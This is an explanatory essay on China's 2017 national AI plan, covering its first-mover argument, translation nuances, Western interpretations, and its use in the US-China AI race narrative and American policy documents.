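# China's first-mover thesis: the 2017 AI plan and the call to seize the strategic initiative

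## What does China's 2017 plan say about moving first?

The New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (the 2017 plan) is China's national strategy for artificial intelligence (AI). The State Council, China's cabinet, completed the plan on 8 July 2017 and released it on 20 July. It covers research, industry, public services, defence, education and law, and sets goals up to 2030.

The State Council's *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017) opens with the aims of seizing a major strategic opportunity in AI, building a first-mover advantage for China, and speeding up the country's rise as a power in science and technology. A first-mover advantage (先发优势) is a benefit gained by being early in a technology or market, which later entrants find hard to remove. The first-mover thesis is the argument that early leaders in AI gain such an advantage, so China must move early.

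### Three steps to 2030

The State Council set a goal for each of three years, with output targets for the "core" AI industry and for related industries that it expected AI to help grow.

| Year | Goal | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Overall technology and applications in step with advanced world levels | over 150 billion yuan | over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; some technologies and applications world-leading | over 400 billion yuan | over 5 trillion yuan |
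| 2030 | Theory, technology and applications world-leading overall; China the world's primary AI innovation centre | over 1 trillion yuan | over 10 trillion yuan |

The plan's targets for the core AI industry require the fastest growth in the first three years. In *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, an early Oxford study of Chinese AI policy, Jeffrey Ding (2018) calculated that the 2020 target meant a tenfold rise from 2017, based on a market research firm's estimate of the industry's size that year. After 2020, the targets imply growth of about 22% a year to 2025 and 20% a year to 2030. Ding put the final target of one trillion yuan at about 151 billion US dollars.

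The word "primary" in the 2030 goal is only one possible translation. The Chinese phrase is 世界主要人工智能创新中心. Chinese has no articles, and 主要 can mean either "main" or "major", so "a major world centre of AI innovation" is also a fair reading. The Communist Party Central Committee's earlier *Outline of the National Innovation-Driven Development Strategy* (2016) sets a similar goal for 2050, translated as "one of the world's main centers of science" in the English version published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The rest of the 2030 passage doesn't make clear which meaning is intended. The State Council wants China to occupy the "commanding heights" of AI technology by then, which sounds like supremacy, but also to have "important" influence on international AI research, which sounds more modest.

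### The wording in Chinese and in English

The English text quoted here is *Full Translation* (2017) from DigiChina, a project that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy. Four specialists produced it within twelve days of the plan's release: Rogier Creemers of the Leiden Asia Centre, Graham Webster of Yale Law School, Paul Triolo of the consultancy Eurasia Group, and Elsa Kania. They first called the document the "Next Generation" plan. In October 2018 Webster changed the title to "New Generation", a more literal translation of 新一代, but left the body unchanged, so one heading still has "next-generation". The difference is slight, but "next" can suggest a technology that doesn't exist yet, and the State Council was describing a stage of AI that had already begun and included deep learning.

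The China Aerospace Studies Institute, a research body of the US Department of the Air Force, republished the translation in a series called *In Their Own Words*. The institute's page has "New Generation" in its title and "Next Generation" in its first sentence.

For the question of moving first, a handful of phrases matter most.

| Chinese phrase | Close English meaning | DigiChina's wording | Whose aim |
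|---|---|---|---|
| 抢抓……重大战略机遇 | hurry to catch a major strategic opportunity | "seize the major strategic opportunity" | China's |
| 构筑……先发优势 | build a first-mover advantage | "build China's first-mover advantage" | China's |
| 掌握主导权 | gain the leading or controlling position | "seize the initiative" | developed countries' |
| 把握……战略主动 | hold the strategic initiative | "seize the strategic initiative" | China's |
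| 抢占先机 | get in ahead of others | "seize the opportunity" | China's |

A strategic opportunity (战略机遇) is a favourable opening for national development that may not last. The strategic initiative (战略主动) is the position of a side that acts on its own plan rather than merely reacting to others. A country can have the opportunity and still fail to gain the initiative. English readers can easily confuse the two because "seize" is used with both.

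The larger loss in translation is a contrast between China and other countries. The State Council writes that the major developed countries are trying to obtain 主导权 (dominance or control) in the new round of international competition in science and technology. For China it uses 战略主动, which describes freedom to act rather than control over others. DigiChina translates the first as "seize the initiative" and the second as "seize the strategic initiative", so in English everyone appears to want the same thing. The contrast in the Chinese flatters China, but a few paragraphs later the State Council also wants China to lead new world trends in AI. The translation also weakens the plan's most openly competitive phrase, 抢占先机, by rendering it as "seize the opportunity". The verb 抢 means to snatch or to race for something.

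### The argument, step by step

The State Council did not set out its case as a formal argument. Put in order, it runs as follows.

1. AI is a strategic technology that will shape economies, societies and national security. *Stated.*
2. The major developed countries are already competing for the leading position in it. *Stated.*
3. AI has entered a new stage, which gives China a historic opportunity to make a leap forward. *Stated.*
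4. The opportunity will not stay open, so a country that waits will find it harder to succeed. *Implicit, though the verb 抢 strongly suggests it.*
5. A country that takes an early lead in AI will keep much of the advantage. *Implicit.*
6. The Chinese state, together with Chinese companies, can bring such a lead about. *Stated.*
7. Therefore China must act now and build a first-mover advantage. *Stated.*

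The plan's case for moving first depends almost entirely on the premise that an early lead lasts. If it doesn't, moving first would bring only a few years of advantage, perhaps at great expense. The plan never defends this premise. It builds it into the term 先发优势 ("first-mover advantage"), which assumes that being first yields an advantage worth building.

The State Council wants Chinese firms to lead in setting international standards, accumulate patents, build supply chains and software platforms around themselves, and attract the world's best researchers. Each of these could in principle make an early lead last. But the plan presents them as tasks for officials and companies, and does not explain why a rival could not later write its own standards or hire the researchers away.

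Some of the plan's own evidence suggests that a first mover's lead may not last. The plan reports that China, a late starter, already ranked second in the world in AI papers and invention patents and led in speech and image recognition. If so, earlier leaders had failed to keep their advantage in those fields. The plan's goals of drawing level by 2020 and leading by 2030 also assume that today's leaders can be overtaken. The thesis therefore requires leads to be easy to lose now but hard to lose once China is ahead. Both could be true if leads are easy to lose only when a technology enters a new stage. The plan's emphasis on a "new stage", and on research that might change the whole paradigm of AI, fits this reading. But the plan gives no reason to think that another new stage won't arrive soon after China takes the lead.

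The plan's goals are industrial upgrading, public services, social control and military strength, spread over more than a decade. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across most cognitive tasks, appears in one line of a list of research topics, as 通用人工智能. DigiChina translated the term as "common AI", so an English reader would probably not recognise it as AGI. The State Council's reasoning does not depend on a single invention that would end the contest.

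### Weaknesses, openness and risk

The State Council acknowledged that China lagged behind the developed countries and lacked major original results. It described the gap as fairly large in basic theory, core algorithms, key equipment, high-end chips, major products and systems, materials, components, and software. (DigiChina's translation merges these two points and omits "fairly large".) Chinese research institutes and companies had not yet built an ecosystem with international influence, and China had far less top talent than it needed. The State Council also cited China's growing technical capability, mass of data, huge demand for applications, and open market as advantages. China was behind but hoped to lead, so the plan's first goal was only to catch up.

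The drafters wanted China to get ahead while staying open to other countries. One of the plan's four basic principles is "open-source and open", under which they endorse sharing code and results, and taking part in AI research and governance worldwide. The principle also covers the two-way transfer of technology between civilian and military users, so openness has a strategic purpose too. Elsewhere the drafters invite foreign companies to set up research centres in China, encourage Chinese firms to buy and invest abroad, and call for international AI organisations and joint standards. This openness is somewhat at odds with the first-mover thesis, because open-source code spreads a pioneer's work to its followers, as does the public patent pool that the drafters propose to help new AI technologies spread.

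Another of the four principles is that the market should direct much of the work. Companies are to choose the technical routes and play the main role in setting product standards, while the government plans, funds, regulates and guards against risks. Ding found that ministries, local governments, laboratories and private firms were each pursuing their own interests, and warned against seeing them as a single system under central command.

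The State Council warns that AI is a disruptive technology that may change employment, unsettle law and social ethics, violate privacy and challenge international norms. It wants AI to remain "safe, reliable, and controllable". The plan's timetable calls for the first ethical norms and rules in some areas by 2020, initial laws and an ability to assess and control AI safety by 2025, and a fuller legal system by 2030. Officials are to watch the effect on jobs in the near term and the effect on social ethics in the long term.

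DigiChina's English translation loses a little of this. It renders "social ethics" as "social theories" in one passage, and in the paragraph on guiding ideology it omits a clause about meeting risks and challenges with foresight (前瞻应对风险挑战). These errors look like slips in a long, hurried job, and the main warnings are intact. Neither version contains any discussion of whether haste could itself add to the danger. The drafters treat speed and safety as tasks that the same government can pursue together.

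### Where the argument came from

Most of this wording predates 2017, and much of it was not specific to AI. On 29 October 2015 the Communist Party's Central Committee adopted a communiqué and a set of proposals for the country's next five-year plan. Soochow University's *教职工政治学习参考资料* (2015), a pack of study materials for the university's staff, reprints both. In both documents, the Central Committee calls for development that leads, relies more on innovation, and makes more use of first-mover advantages (更多发挥先发优势). In the communiqué, it also says China is in an "important period of strategic opportunity".

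*The 13th Five-Year Plan for Economic and Social Development*, Central Compilation & Translation Press' authorised translation of the plan for 2016 to 2020, translates the Chinese phrase for "first-mover advantage" as "greater incentives for first innovators", which sounds like a subsidy for inventors. Anyone who knew the five-year plan only in English could easily have thought "first-mover advantage" was a new idea when it appeared in the AI plan.

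The Communist Party Central Committee gave a historical reason for this urgency in its innovation strategy of May 2016, which named missed technological revolutions as a major cause of China's "stagnation in the modern era". The Chinese text, *国家创新驱动发展战略纲要* (2016), uses the harsher phrase 落后挨打 (roughly "backward and beaten"), a stock expression for China's defeats by foreign powers in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. The strategy adds that only countries at the forefront of innovation can win the initiative in their own development.

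Xi Jinping, the Party's leader, had been making the same connection for some years. Science and Technology Daily's *把创新写在我们的旗帜上* (2017), a page of excerpts from his speeches, quotes him saying in June 2014 that every technological revolution since the sixteenth century had deeply affected the balance of world power. In September 2013 he had told the Politburo that a new revolution was coming just as China needed to change its growth model, and called this a rare and major opportunity.

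The rest of the AI plan's argument had appeared by July 2016 in the State Council's *National 13th Five-Year Plan for S&T Innovation* (2016). That plan combines first-mover advantages with a call to "take the strategic initiative" in a new round of global competition in science and technology. It also states explicitly a warning about delay that the AI plan only implies: China faces a period of strategic opportunity, but also a risk "that the gap will grow wider". It lists AI as one of several fast-moving fields, alongside biotechnology, clean energy and new materials. A year later, the AI plan applied this general argument to a single technology. Since the argument was not made for AI, it is less surprising that the AI plan gives no AI-specific reason to think a lead would last.

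### From latecomer to first mover

The opposite of "first-mover advantage" is the latecomer advantage (后发优势). A country that follows can copy what works and avoid the pioneer's costs and mistakes. In June 2016, a commentary on Zhejiang Online (2016), a provincial news site, still counted this among China's strengths, on the grounds that China could get closer to the frontier by importing, absorbing and improving foreign technology.

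Such a strategy becomes less effective as it succeeds, because a country close to the frontier has less left to copy. A month before the AI plan, four Chinese economists made this point in terms of growth rates in *以构建中国特色的国家创新体系跨越中等收入陷阱* (Gong, Wei and colleagues, 2017). They argued that a developing country escapes the "middle-income trap", in which growth stalls before the country becomes rich, only if its own research improves its technology faster than the frontier countries' research improves theirs. They were writing about whole economies, not AI. Their condition is also weaker than the first-mover thesis, because a country can improve faster than the leaders while still behind them.

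Officials also wanted to make China less dependent on foreign technology. In the May 2016 strategy, the Party leadership complains that others control some of China's critical core technologies, and promises to reverse this "passive situation" by 2020. Passivity (被动) is the ordinary Chinese opposite of initiative (主动), which helps explain why, to officials, 战略主动 (strategic initiative) meant that no foreign supplier could hold China back. The strategy describes Chinese innovation as mostly "catching up", with some "pulling even" and "taking the lead", and aims to make the last two the norm. Still, importing and absorbing foreign technology remained official policy, and the 2017 plan encourages Chinese AI firms to make acquisitions abroad.

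### The effect of AlphaGo

The usual explanation for why China applied this general doctrine to AI is the success of AlphaGo, a program from Google's laboratory DeepMind that plays the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat the South Korean master Lee Sedol by four games to one. Go is an ancient Chinese game, and more than 280 million people in China watched the match, according to an extract from a book by the investor Kai-Fu Lee that Asia Society published. Kai-Fu Lee describes an AI "fever" that began overnight but fell somewhat short of the American reaction to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957. In May 2017, weeks before the State Council completed its plan, AlphaGo also beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie.

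There is less evidence that AlphaGo influenced officials in particular than the number of retellings suggests. Ding reports that two professors who had advised on the plan called AlphaGo's mastery of Go a "Sputnik moment" that made the government reconsider its AI strategy at once. The news site Quartz cites two unnamed professors as saying that the defeats played a role in the plan's ambitions. An article from CNAS (2017), the Center for a New American Security in Washington, cites two professors as saying that the games galvanised politicians. All three accounts rely on what the same two advisers told *The New York Times*, so they count as a single source, though the advisers were well placed to know.

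The policy record supports them in part. Ding's chronology shows AI rising quickly on the official agenda after the match. It received a three-year plan, ranked sixth among 69 tasks in a plan for emerging industries, and in 2017 appeared for the first time in the premier's annual report. But AI was not among the fifteen science and technology "megaprojects" that the government announced in July 2016, four months after Lee Sedol's defeat. Officials added it only in February 2017, so their conviction seems to have grown gradually.

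The Central Committee had called for first-mover advantages more than four months before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, so the match does not explain why Chinese leaders wanted China to stop following and start leading. It probably did help persuade them to seek such an advantage in AI.

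## How did Western readers interpret the plan?

Between 2017 and 2019, Western analysts interpreted the plan in three main ways. Some saw a bid for dominance over the United States, some a programme for China's own development, and some a real ambition in a country that was still well behind. The translators themselves disagreed, so poor translation can't explain the split. *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) includes three separately signed analyses alongside the translation, and Elsa Kania expresses much more concern in hers than Rogier Creemers does in his.

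### A bid for dominance

The best-known interpretation came from Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and head of a board that advised the Pentagon on innovation. In *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (Schmidt, 2017), delivered on 1 November 2017, he told officials and researchers that he had read the plan and that it was "pretty simple". He said China would catch up by 2020, be "better than us" by 2025, and "dominate the industries of AI" by 2030. Schmidt wanted the United States to respond as it had to Sputnik, with a national effort that included more research funding and more open immigration. Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary also associated with the phrase "Sputnik moment", was in the audience. Chinese advisers had made the same comparison about AlphaGo's victories, so people in both countries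 thought their own had been caught off guard.

Kania made a more careful case. She argued that Chinese leaders saw AI as a core part of international competition and that China might overtake the United States. Her evidence included the plan's support for research that could change the whole approach to AI, such as brain-inspired computing, and its emphasis on military-civil fusion, the policy of sharing technology and resources between civilian and military users. She added that turning civilian breakthroughs to military use would not always be easy. Her tone was sharper by December 2017, when she wrote in CNAS's *China Is On a Whole-of-Nation Push for AI* (2017) that China was open about the military and geopolitical advantage it hoped to gain.

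Gregory Allen, also of CNAS, made four trips to China in the second half of 2018 and met diplomats, heads of military AI research, think-tank scholars and company executives. In his CNAS report *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), he concluded that China's leaders, including Xi Jinping, believed that being at the forefront of AI was critical to future military and economic power. Xi had told a Politburo study session in October 2018 that China must be in the "front ranks" of AI theory and hold the "high ground" in core technologies. The armed forces had set up two research centres for AI and unmanned systems that year, with more than 200 staff between them. One Chinese scholar told Allen that the United States would probably spend too much on mature weapons and too little on the new systems that could make them obsolete.

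Most of this evidence dates from after the plan, and some of it from after the United States cut off the Chinese electronics maker ZTE from American parts, which made self-reliance more urgent. It is therefore a better guide to what Chinese leaders thought in 2018 than to what the drafters meant in 2017. Allen also narrows one passage of the plan, writing that it identifies AI as a "historic opportunity" for leapfrogging in national security. The plan describes a leap in the nation's overall competitiveness and mentions national security alongside economic and social development.

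The plan still gives this reading solid support. Military-civil fusion is one of its six main tasks, under which the State Council wants AI to support "command and decision-making, military deduction, defense equipment" and to become "quickly embedded" in defence innovation, in DigiChina's translation. ("Military deduction" is a clumsy translation of 军事推演, or war-gaming.) The plan also lists defence among the uses of AI it expects by 2025 and 2030. The army helped carry out the plan too. *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018) counted three military organisations in the office that the government set up for the purpose. However, the task on military-civil fusion is the shortest of the six.

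"Commanding heights" (制高点) is weaker evidence than it looks. The State Council uses the phrase twice for AI technology, and it is originally a military term for ground from which an army can control the area below. But Chinese writers use this language very widely. Allen quotes Tan Tieniu, a senior official of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who said that Google, IBM, Microsoft and Facebook had "seized the innovative high ground" by building chips, operating systems and cloud services. Ding quotes Chinese researchers who wanted their country to take the strategic high ground in AI and counted leadership in AI ethics as part of it. In these cases, the phrase means a strong position that others have to take into account, and doesn't imply that one country holds all of the high ground.

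### Schmidt's summary and the text

Schmidt's three phrases follow the plan's three steps, so it is easy to check what he changed.

| Year | Schmidt | The plan, in DigiChina's translation | What Schmidt changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | "caught up" | "in step with globally advanced levels"; industry in the "first echelon internationally" | Very little |
| 2025 | "better than us" | "some technologies and applications achieve a world-leading level" | Dropped "some"; made the United States the measure |
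| 2030 | "dominate the industries of AI" | theories, technologies and applications at "world-leading levels"; "the world's primary AI innovation center" | Turned leading into dominating |

Schmidt's most serious change was to the 2025 goal. The State Council wanted China to reach the top level in part of the field by then, which China could do while remaining behind the United States in most of it. Schmidt's version of the 2030 goal has more support, since the plan calls for leadership across the whole field. But several countries can be at a "world-leading level" at once, and even a country that is clearly first need not dominate an industry. Ding summarized the steps as catching up, becoming *one of* the world leaders, and achieving primacy in AI innovation. This is close to Schmidt's version, but it doesn't name a rival for China to beat.

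The "us" is Schmidt's addition too. The plan never mentions the United States, in the State Council's Chinese text or in English. It refers only to "developed countries", once as competitors and once as the standard that China falls short of. The drafters surely still had the United States in mind. Ding cites analysts who noticed similarities between the plan and the Obama administration's 2016 AI reports, and he quotes a 2017 Chinese book that calls the United States "undoubtedly the forerunner" in AI research. He also warns against "mirror-imaging", the assumption that another country interprets events as one's own would.

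Schmidt presented this as China's stated aim, not as his own forecast. When someone in the audience asked about the next five years, he said he expected the American lead to continue, with the two countries "possibly" level by the end, and that it was hard to see how China could have passed the United States by then. Defense One's headline, *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt*, turned his paraphrase of a Chinese target into his own prediction, although the article quotes his remarks on the American lead. Military.com did the same in *Google Exec*. The English translation may have contributed to the misreading, since it says that China "will" reach the goals for 2020 and 2025, while the Chinese text has no equivalent word there.

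Other careful readers made similar slips. Allen wrote in CNAS's *China’s Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* (2017) that China had announced it would lead the world in AI by 2025, five years before the plan's target date for overall leadership. Triolo and Goodrich called reports that China had already surpassed the United States "unfounded," yet a table in their essay describes the plan as a roadmap for China to "dominate" AI by 2030.

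### A domestic development plan

Creemers started from the way the Chinese state makes plans. The Party leadership identifies a main "contradiction" in society, which in 2017 was between the nation's high material needs and its lagging productivity, and officials derive smaller problems from it. Science and technology had been part of the answer since Deng Xiaoping led China in the 1980s. On this view, the AI plan continued an older campaign to put government and industry online, and its main targets were the cost of health care in an ageing society, traffic in the big cities, and civil servants who were not accountable enough.

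Creemers also thought that the plan lacked the focus of a real race. It was "not a moonshot", he said, because the Moon programme had one clear objective. He compared the plan to a child's list for Santa, with little about how to get the presents apart from spending money. In his view, some passages were there only to "soothe ruffled feathers" in a bureaucracy that needs consensus. He rejected the idea of a "ploy for world domination" but warned against treating the plan as mere paperwork, because its drafters had spent real political capital on it and he expected considerable resources to follow.

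Much of the plan fits this description. The State Council asks for smart courts, farms and fisheries, care for the elderly, earthquake monitoring and AI lessons in schools. But the plan discusses international competition before the economy or public services, and it links AI to national security from the start. The domestic uses show that China's leaders had other goals, but they could still have wanted an advantage over other countries.

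Paul Triolo and Graham Webster thought the Ministry of Science and Technology, which they described as "waning", stood to gain from the plan. The plan ties AI to nearly every other major science programme and places the implementation office inside that ministry. In *Beijing's AI Strategy*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations in August 2017, Laskai likewise saw the ministry trying to regain control of high technology from other ministries and the science academies. Wang Zhigang, a vice-minister of science and technology, presented the plan in Xinhua's *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017).

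Ding found evidence of this rivalry in official documents. A 2016 AI plan had made four agencies responsible for the industry. The 2017 plan gave the new office to the science ministry and did not mention the other three. One of those three, the industry ministry, issued its own AI action plan in December 2017. This is good evidence about who gained from the 2017 plan's details, but weaker evidence about its overall goal. A ministry that wants money and authority will promise what China's leaders already want, which in 2017 included world leadership in technology.

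Triolo and Webster also doubted that "leading in AI" had a single meaning. Many applications depend on data from a particular language or place, so a country might lead in some and trail in others. A Chinese company could build the best Chinese-language system and still be unable to sell the same service in other languages, and self-driving cars need detailed maps of the roads they use. Triolo and Webster expected China to be among the leaders in several applications by 2030, mainly because private companies were already investing heavily. If they were right, China could meet the plan's targets without the plan having made much difference.

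### Real ambition from a weaker position

Ding accepted that China wanted to lead the world in AI, but thought that many Western accounts misjudged both its policy and its strength. His 2018 report sets out to correct four myths:

- **The plan was the start of China's AI policy.** Local governments and companies were already making plans. A month earlier the city of Tianjin had announced an AI fund of five billion US dollars.
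- **China's approach is top-down and monolithic.** In practice, many bodies were pursuing interests of their own.
- **China is winning the AI arms race.** Its capabilities were about half of America's, and it might not define "winning" in the same way.
- **There is little or no discussion of AI safety and ethics in China.** A substantive debate was emerging. A book from the technology company Tencent's research institute called for "strong regulations", although other Chinese AI leaders dismissed such talk.

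Ding thought economic benefit was the main immediate reason for China's interest in AI. Creemers held a similar view, but Ding took the goal of leadership more seriously.

The claim about China's capabilities comes from Ding's AI Potential Index, which covers four drivers of AI progress: hardware, data, research, and the commercial AI sector. For each driver, he chose one or more measures and calculated each country's share of the world total. He averaged the measures within each driver, then averaged the four drivers with equal weight. A score of 100 would mean one country had complete control of AI technology.

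| Driver | Measures | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor production; funding for makers of reconfigurable chips | 5.8% | 46.2% |
| Data | Mobile phone users | 20.0% | 5.5% |
| Research | AI experts; presentations at a leading AI conference | 16.8% | 37.3% |
| Commercial sector | AI companies; investment in them, 2012–2016; start-up funding, 2017 | 25.9% | 41.1% |
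| **Index** | **Average of the four drivers** | **17** | **33** |

China was ahead only in data, which many people at the time considered its decisive advantage. Ding used the index to test that idea and calculated that data would have to matter more than four times as much as each of the other drivers for China to draw level. His figures give a ratio of about 5.2, so his conclusion is slightly stronger than he stated.

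He called the index a "first-cut" estimate and said its exact numbers mattered less than their relative sizes. It uses the number of mobile phone users as a crude stand-in for data, its conference figures are from 2015, and it can't account for the quality of data or the most gifted researchers. China's score also depends heavily on its share of the world's funding for AI start-ups, which rose from 11.3% in 2016 to 48% in 2017. With the 2016 figure, China's score would have been 14. But the American lead in chips was so large that no reasonable choice of year for start-up funding would have put China ahead.

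Allen heard a more confident view in China a few months later. A 2018 Tsinghua University report described AI as a race between "two giants" and ranked China first in AI papers, patents and venture capital, but only eighth in top AI talent, with 977 people against 5,518 in the United States. Chinese officials and executives also told Allen they were behind in technical standards, software platforms and semiconductors. So two analysts, one worried about military power and the other about exaggeration, found much the same weaknesses.

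### Audience, intent and force

These readers agreed on most of the facts, including China's weakness in chips, but disagreed about whom the State Council was addressing. Schmidt read the plan as a declaration to the world ("they have announced their strategy!"), while Laskai read it as a signal to officials about the leadership's priorities. The covering notice supports Laskai. DigiChina left it out, but it appears in the State Council's *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), an English version from the Foundation for Law and International Affairs. In the notice, the State Council asks provincial governments, ministries and other state bodies to "please carefully implement" the plan. But the Chinese notice also marks the document for public release, so the State Council knew that foreigners would read it. A government's instructions to its own officials can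 also reveal its aims at least as well as a speech to outsiders.

The disagreement about intent is harder to settle, because the plan names national strength, prosperity and security without ranking them. Later evidence is mixed. In July 2018 Fu Ying, a senior figure in China's legislature, called for cooperation to prevent the threat that AI posed to mankind, and that September a government think tank warned against AI arms races. Meanwhile, China was developing and exporting increasingly autonomous weapons. Allen did not think this proved the warnings insincere, since states have often deplored arms races while taking part in them.

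Analysts also disagreed about how binding such a plan is. The 2017 plan requires a schedule, a responsible body for each task and yearly reviews, but it lets officials adjust the goals as technology changes and contains no overall budget. Triolo and Goodrich recalled that earlier national campaigns for the "internet of things" and "big data" had seemed to fade, but *China's AI Ambitions*, from the European Chamber, a business association in China, noted that State Council papers tend to mobilise local governments and companies quickly. The AI plan did so, at least at first. Shanghai and several provinces issued AI plans within months, and by 2019 at least two regional governments had each committed 100 billion yuan, according to Allen. The State Council did not address its notice to private companies, but the science ministry soon named Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and the speech-recognition company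 iFlytek as a "national team" for AI and gave each of them a field to lead.

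## What part has the plan played in the idea of a US-China AI race?

In the race narrative, AI development is a contest between the United States and China that one side will win. The 2017 plan gave this narrative a date, 2030, and some of its best documentary evidence. Since then, American officials have made larger claims about what the winner would gain and have referred less to the State Council's text.

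The plan became an argument for American action within months. In December 2017, CNAS published Kania's article on China's "whole-of-nation" push under a headline saying that the United States must match it. Two months later, Triolo and Goodrich noted that the media had focused on the 2030 goal, although DigiChina had also pointed to less flashy aims such as building a system of AI regulation. By 2020, the Pentagon's annual report to Congress on China's military named the plan and gave its goals for 2025 and 2030.

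### Four official documents

The plan's place in American policy is easiest to follow through four documents. The first is the *Draft Final Report* (2021) of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Schmidt chaired. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) set out the chip export controls of October 2022. *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, called for a national AGI programme. The fourth is the AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025.

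| Document | China's aim, in the drafters' words | Reference to the 2017 plan | What the drafters wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSCAI, January 2021 | "to lead the world in AI by 2030" | Footnote to the DigiChina translation | Victory in a broad technology competition |
| Bureau of Industry and Security, October 2022 | "to become the world leader in AI by 2030" | None beside the 2030 goal | Limits on China's access to advanced chips |
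| USCC, November 2024 | "to dominate technologies of the future" | None in the summary, findings or recommendations | A "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | None in the opening | None in the opening | "Global dominance" in AI |

The 2021 commissioners reported the plan's goal and date accurately. But they went beyond what their footnote supported when they described China as carrying out a "centrally-directed systematic plan" to extract AI knowledge from abroad through espionage, recruitment, technology transfer and investment. The State Council did encourage recruitment and foreign acquisitions, but Ding had warned against seeing Chinese AI policy as a single system under central command.

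The American commissioners also made a fuller case for the first-mover thesis than the State Council's plan, which doesn't explain why an early lead might last. They argued that more users produce more data, the data improves the algorithms, and better algorithms attract more users, until a few companies dominate. This mechanism fits search engines and social media better than weapons or factories, though, and the commissioners also wrote that AI tools were spreading broadly and rapidly. They thought the space race was a poor comparison, because American and Chinese researchers shared projects, talent and supply chains.

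Schmidt and Work did not mention the plan in their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, published in the final report of March 2021. They wrote that they took seriously China's ambition "to surpass the United States as the world's AI leader within ...", and that "we must win". Like Schmidt's 2017 speech, the letter defined China's goal relative to the United States, which the State Council had not named when it set the goal. They called their proposed $40 billion for federal AI research a "modest down payment".

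The 2030 goal takes up half a sentence in the export controls and adds little to the argument for them. The Bureau of Industry and Security based its case on nuclear weapons design, hypersonic missiles, faster military decisions and the surveillance of Chinese citizens. It also cited military-civil fusion, a much wider policy than the 2017 plan.

Beliefs about AGI may have influenced the controls privately. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) attributes the controls partly to a belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. It cites the careers of several officials, including one who had studied risks to human survival at Oxford. But by its account, such ideas spread among key members of the administration after the release of ChatGPT, which came a month after the controls. Beliefs about AGI therefore explain the policy's later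 development better than its origin.

In 2024 USCC argued explicitly for moving first. It wrote that whichever country leads in key technologies, "particularly those with first mover advantages", will tip the balance of power in its favour and profit far into the century. The chapter's first recommendation was that Congress fund a programme for "racing to and acquiring" AGI, with multi-year contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies and the highest priority for supplies. The commissioners expected AGI to surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task", a much higher standard than matching people at most tasks. Yet their key findings did not include a Chinese programme to build AGI. They found that the United States led in AI models and computing power, and that it and its allies led in advanced chips.

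The Action Plan opens by stating that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. By then, the claim no longer depended on a Chinese target. Winning had also taken on a different meaning. David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, said victory meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack", and his colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction. Sacks's definition is much closer to what the State Council wanted in 2017, when it told Chinese firms to set international standards and build software platforms and supply chains around themselves.

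### From leading an industry to a decisive advantage

The call for an AGI programme draws on a different argument from the one in the 2017 plan. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, name it the "dominance doctrine" and reconstruct it from its supporters' statements. It runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems become able to do most or all AI research themselves.
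2. Progress speeds up so much that even a small lead keeps growing, and rivals can't catch up.
3. The leader uses its systems to develop new weapons and defences, perhaps good enough to defeat a nuclear deterrent.
4. The leader can then disable its rivals' forces, or shut down their AI programmes, at little cost to itself.

Supporters call the final position a decisive strategic advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thought that in a rapid takeoff "a lead of mere months could be decisive". Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has written about turning a temporary lead into a durable one. The argument also requires that the people who build such a system can control it. If they can't, building it first may bring no advantage.

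This version explains why a lead would last, which the State Council never did, but it makes the plan much weaker evidence that China is racing for a decisive advantage. China could meet all the plan's 2030 targets for industrial output, smart courts and AI lessons without coming near a machine that outperforms all human researchers, or it could build such a machine and miss the targets. An analyst would need evidence about Chinese work on AGI, and the plan has only one line on that, in a list of research topics.

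The 2030 date stayed in use after the argument changed. In March 2025 OpenAI warned the US government of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes this line as typical of the industry.

### The race as a lobbying argument

AI companies had begun to invoke a race with China long before AGI became a common subject in Washington. According to a *New Yorker* report recounted by Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that an "AGI Manhattan Project" was already under way in China, and that his company would need billions in public money to compete. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024, an American commission publicly proposed such a project.

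In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the Senate that restricting American work in areas such as facial recognition would leave the country behind its Chinese competitors. In 2024 opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety testing of powerful models, warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's submission on the Action Plan mentions China more than thirty times and cites it in support of faster data-centre construction, more government purchases and looser copyright rules.

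Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the underlying belief that a country must give up safety oversight to stay ahead. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which did not become law. Its supporters said that America would otherwise lose to China. Abiri objects that the sacrifice makes sense only if the extra speed produces a durable lead, regulation slows companies down, and the gain in security outweighs the new dangers.

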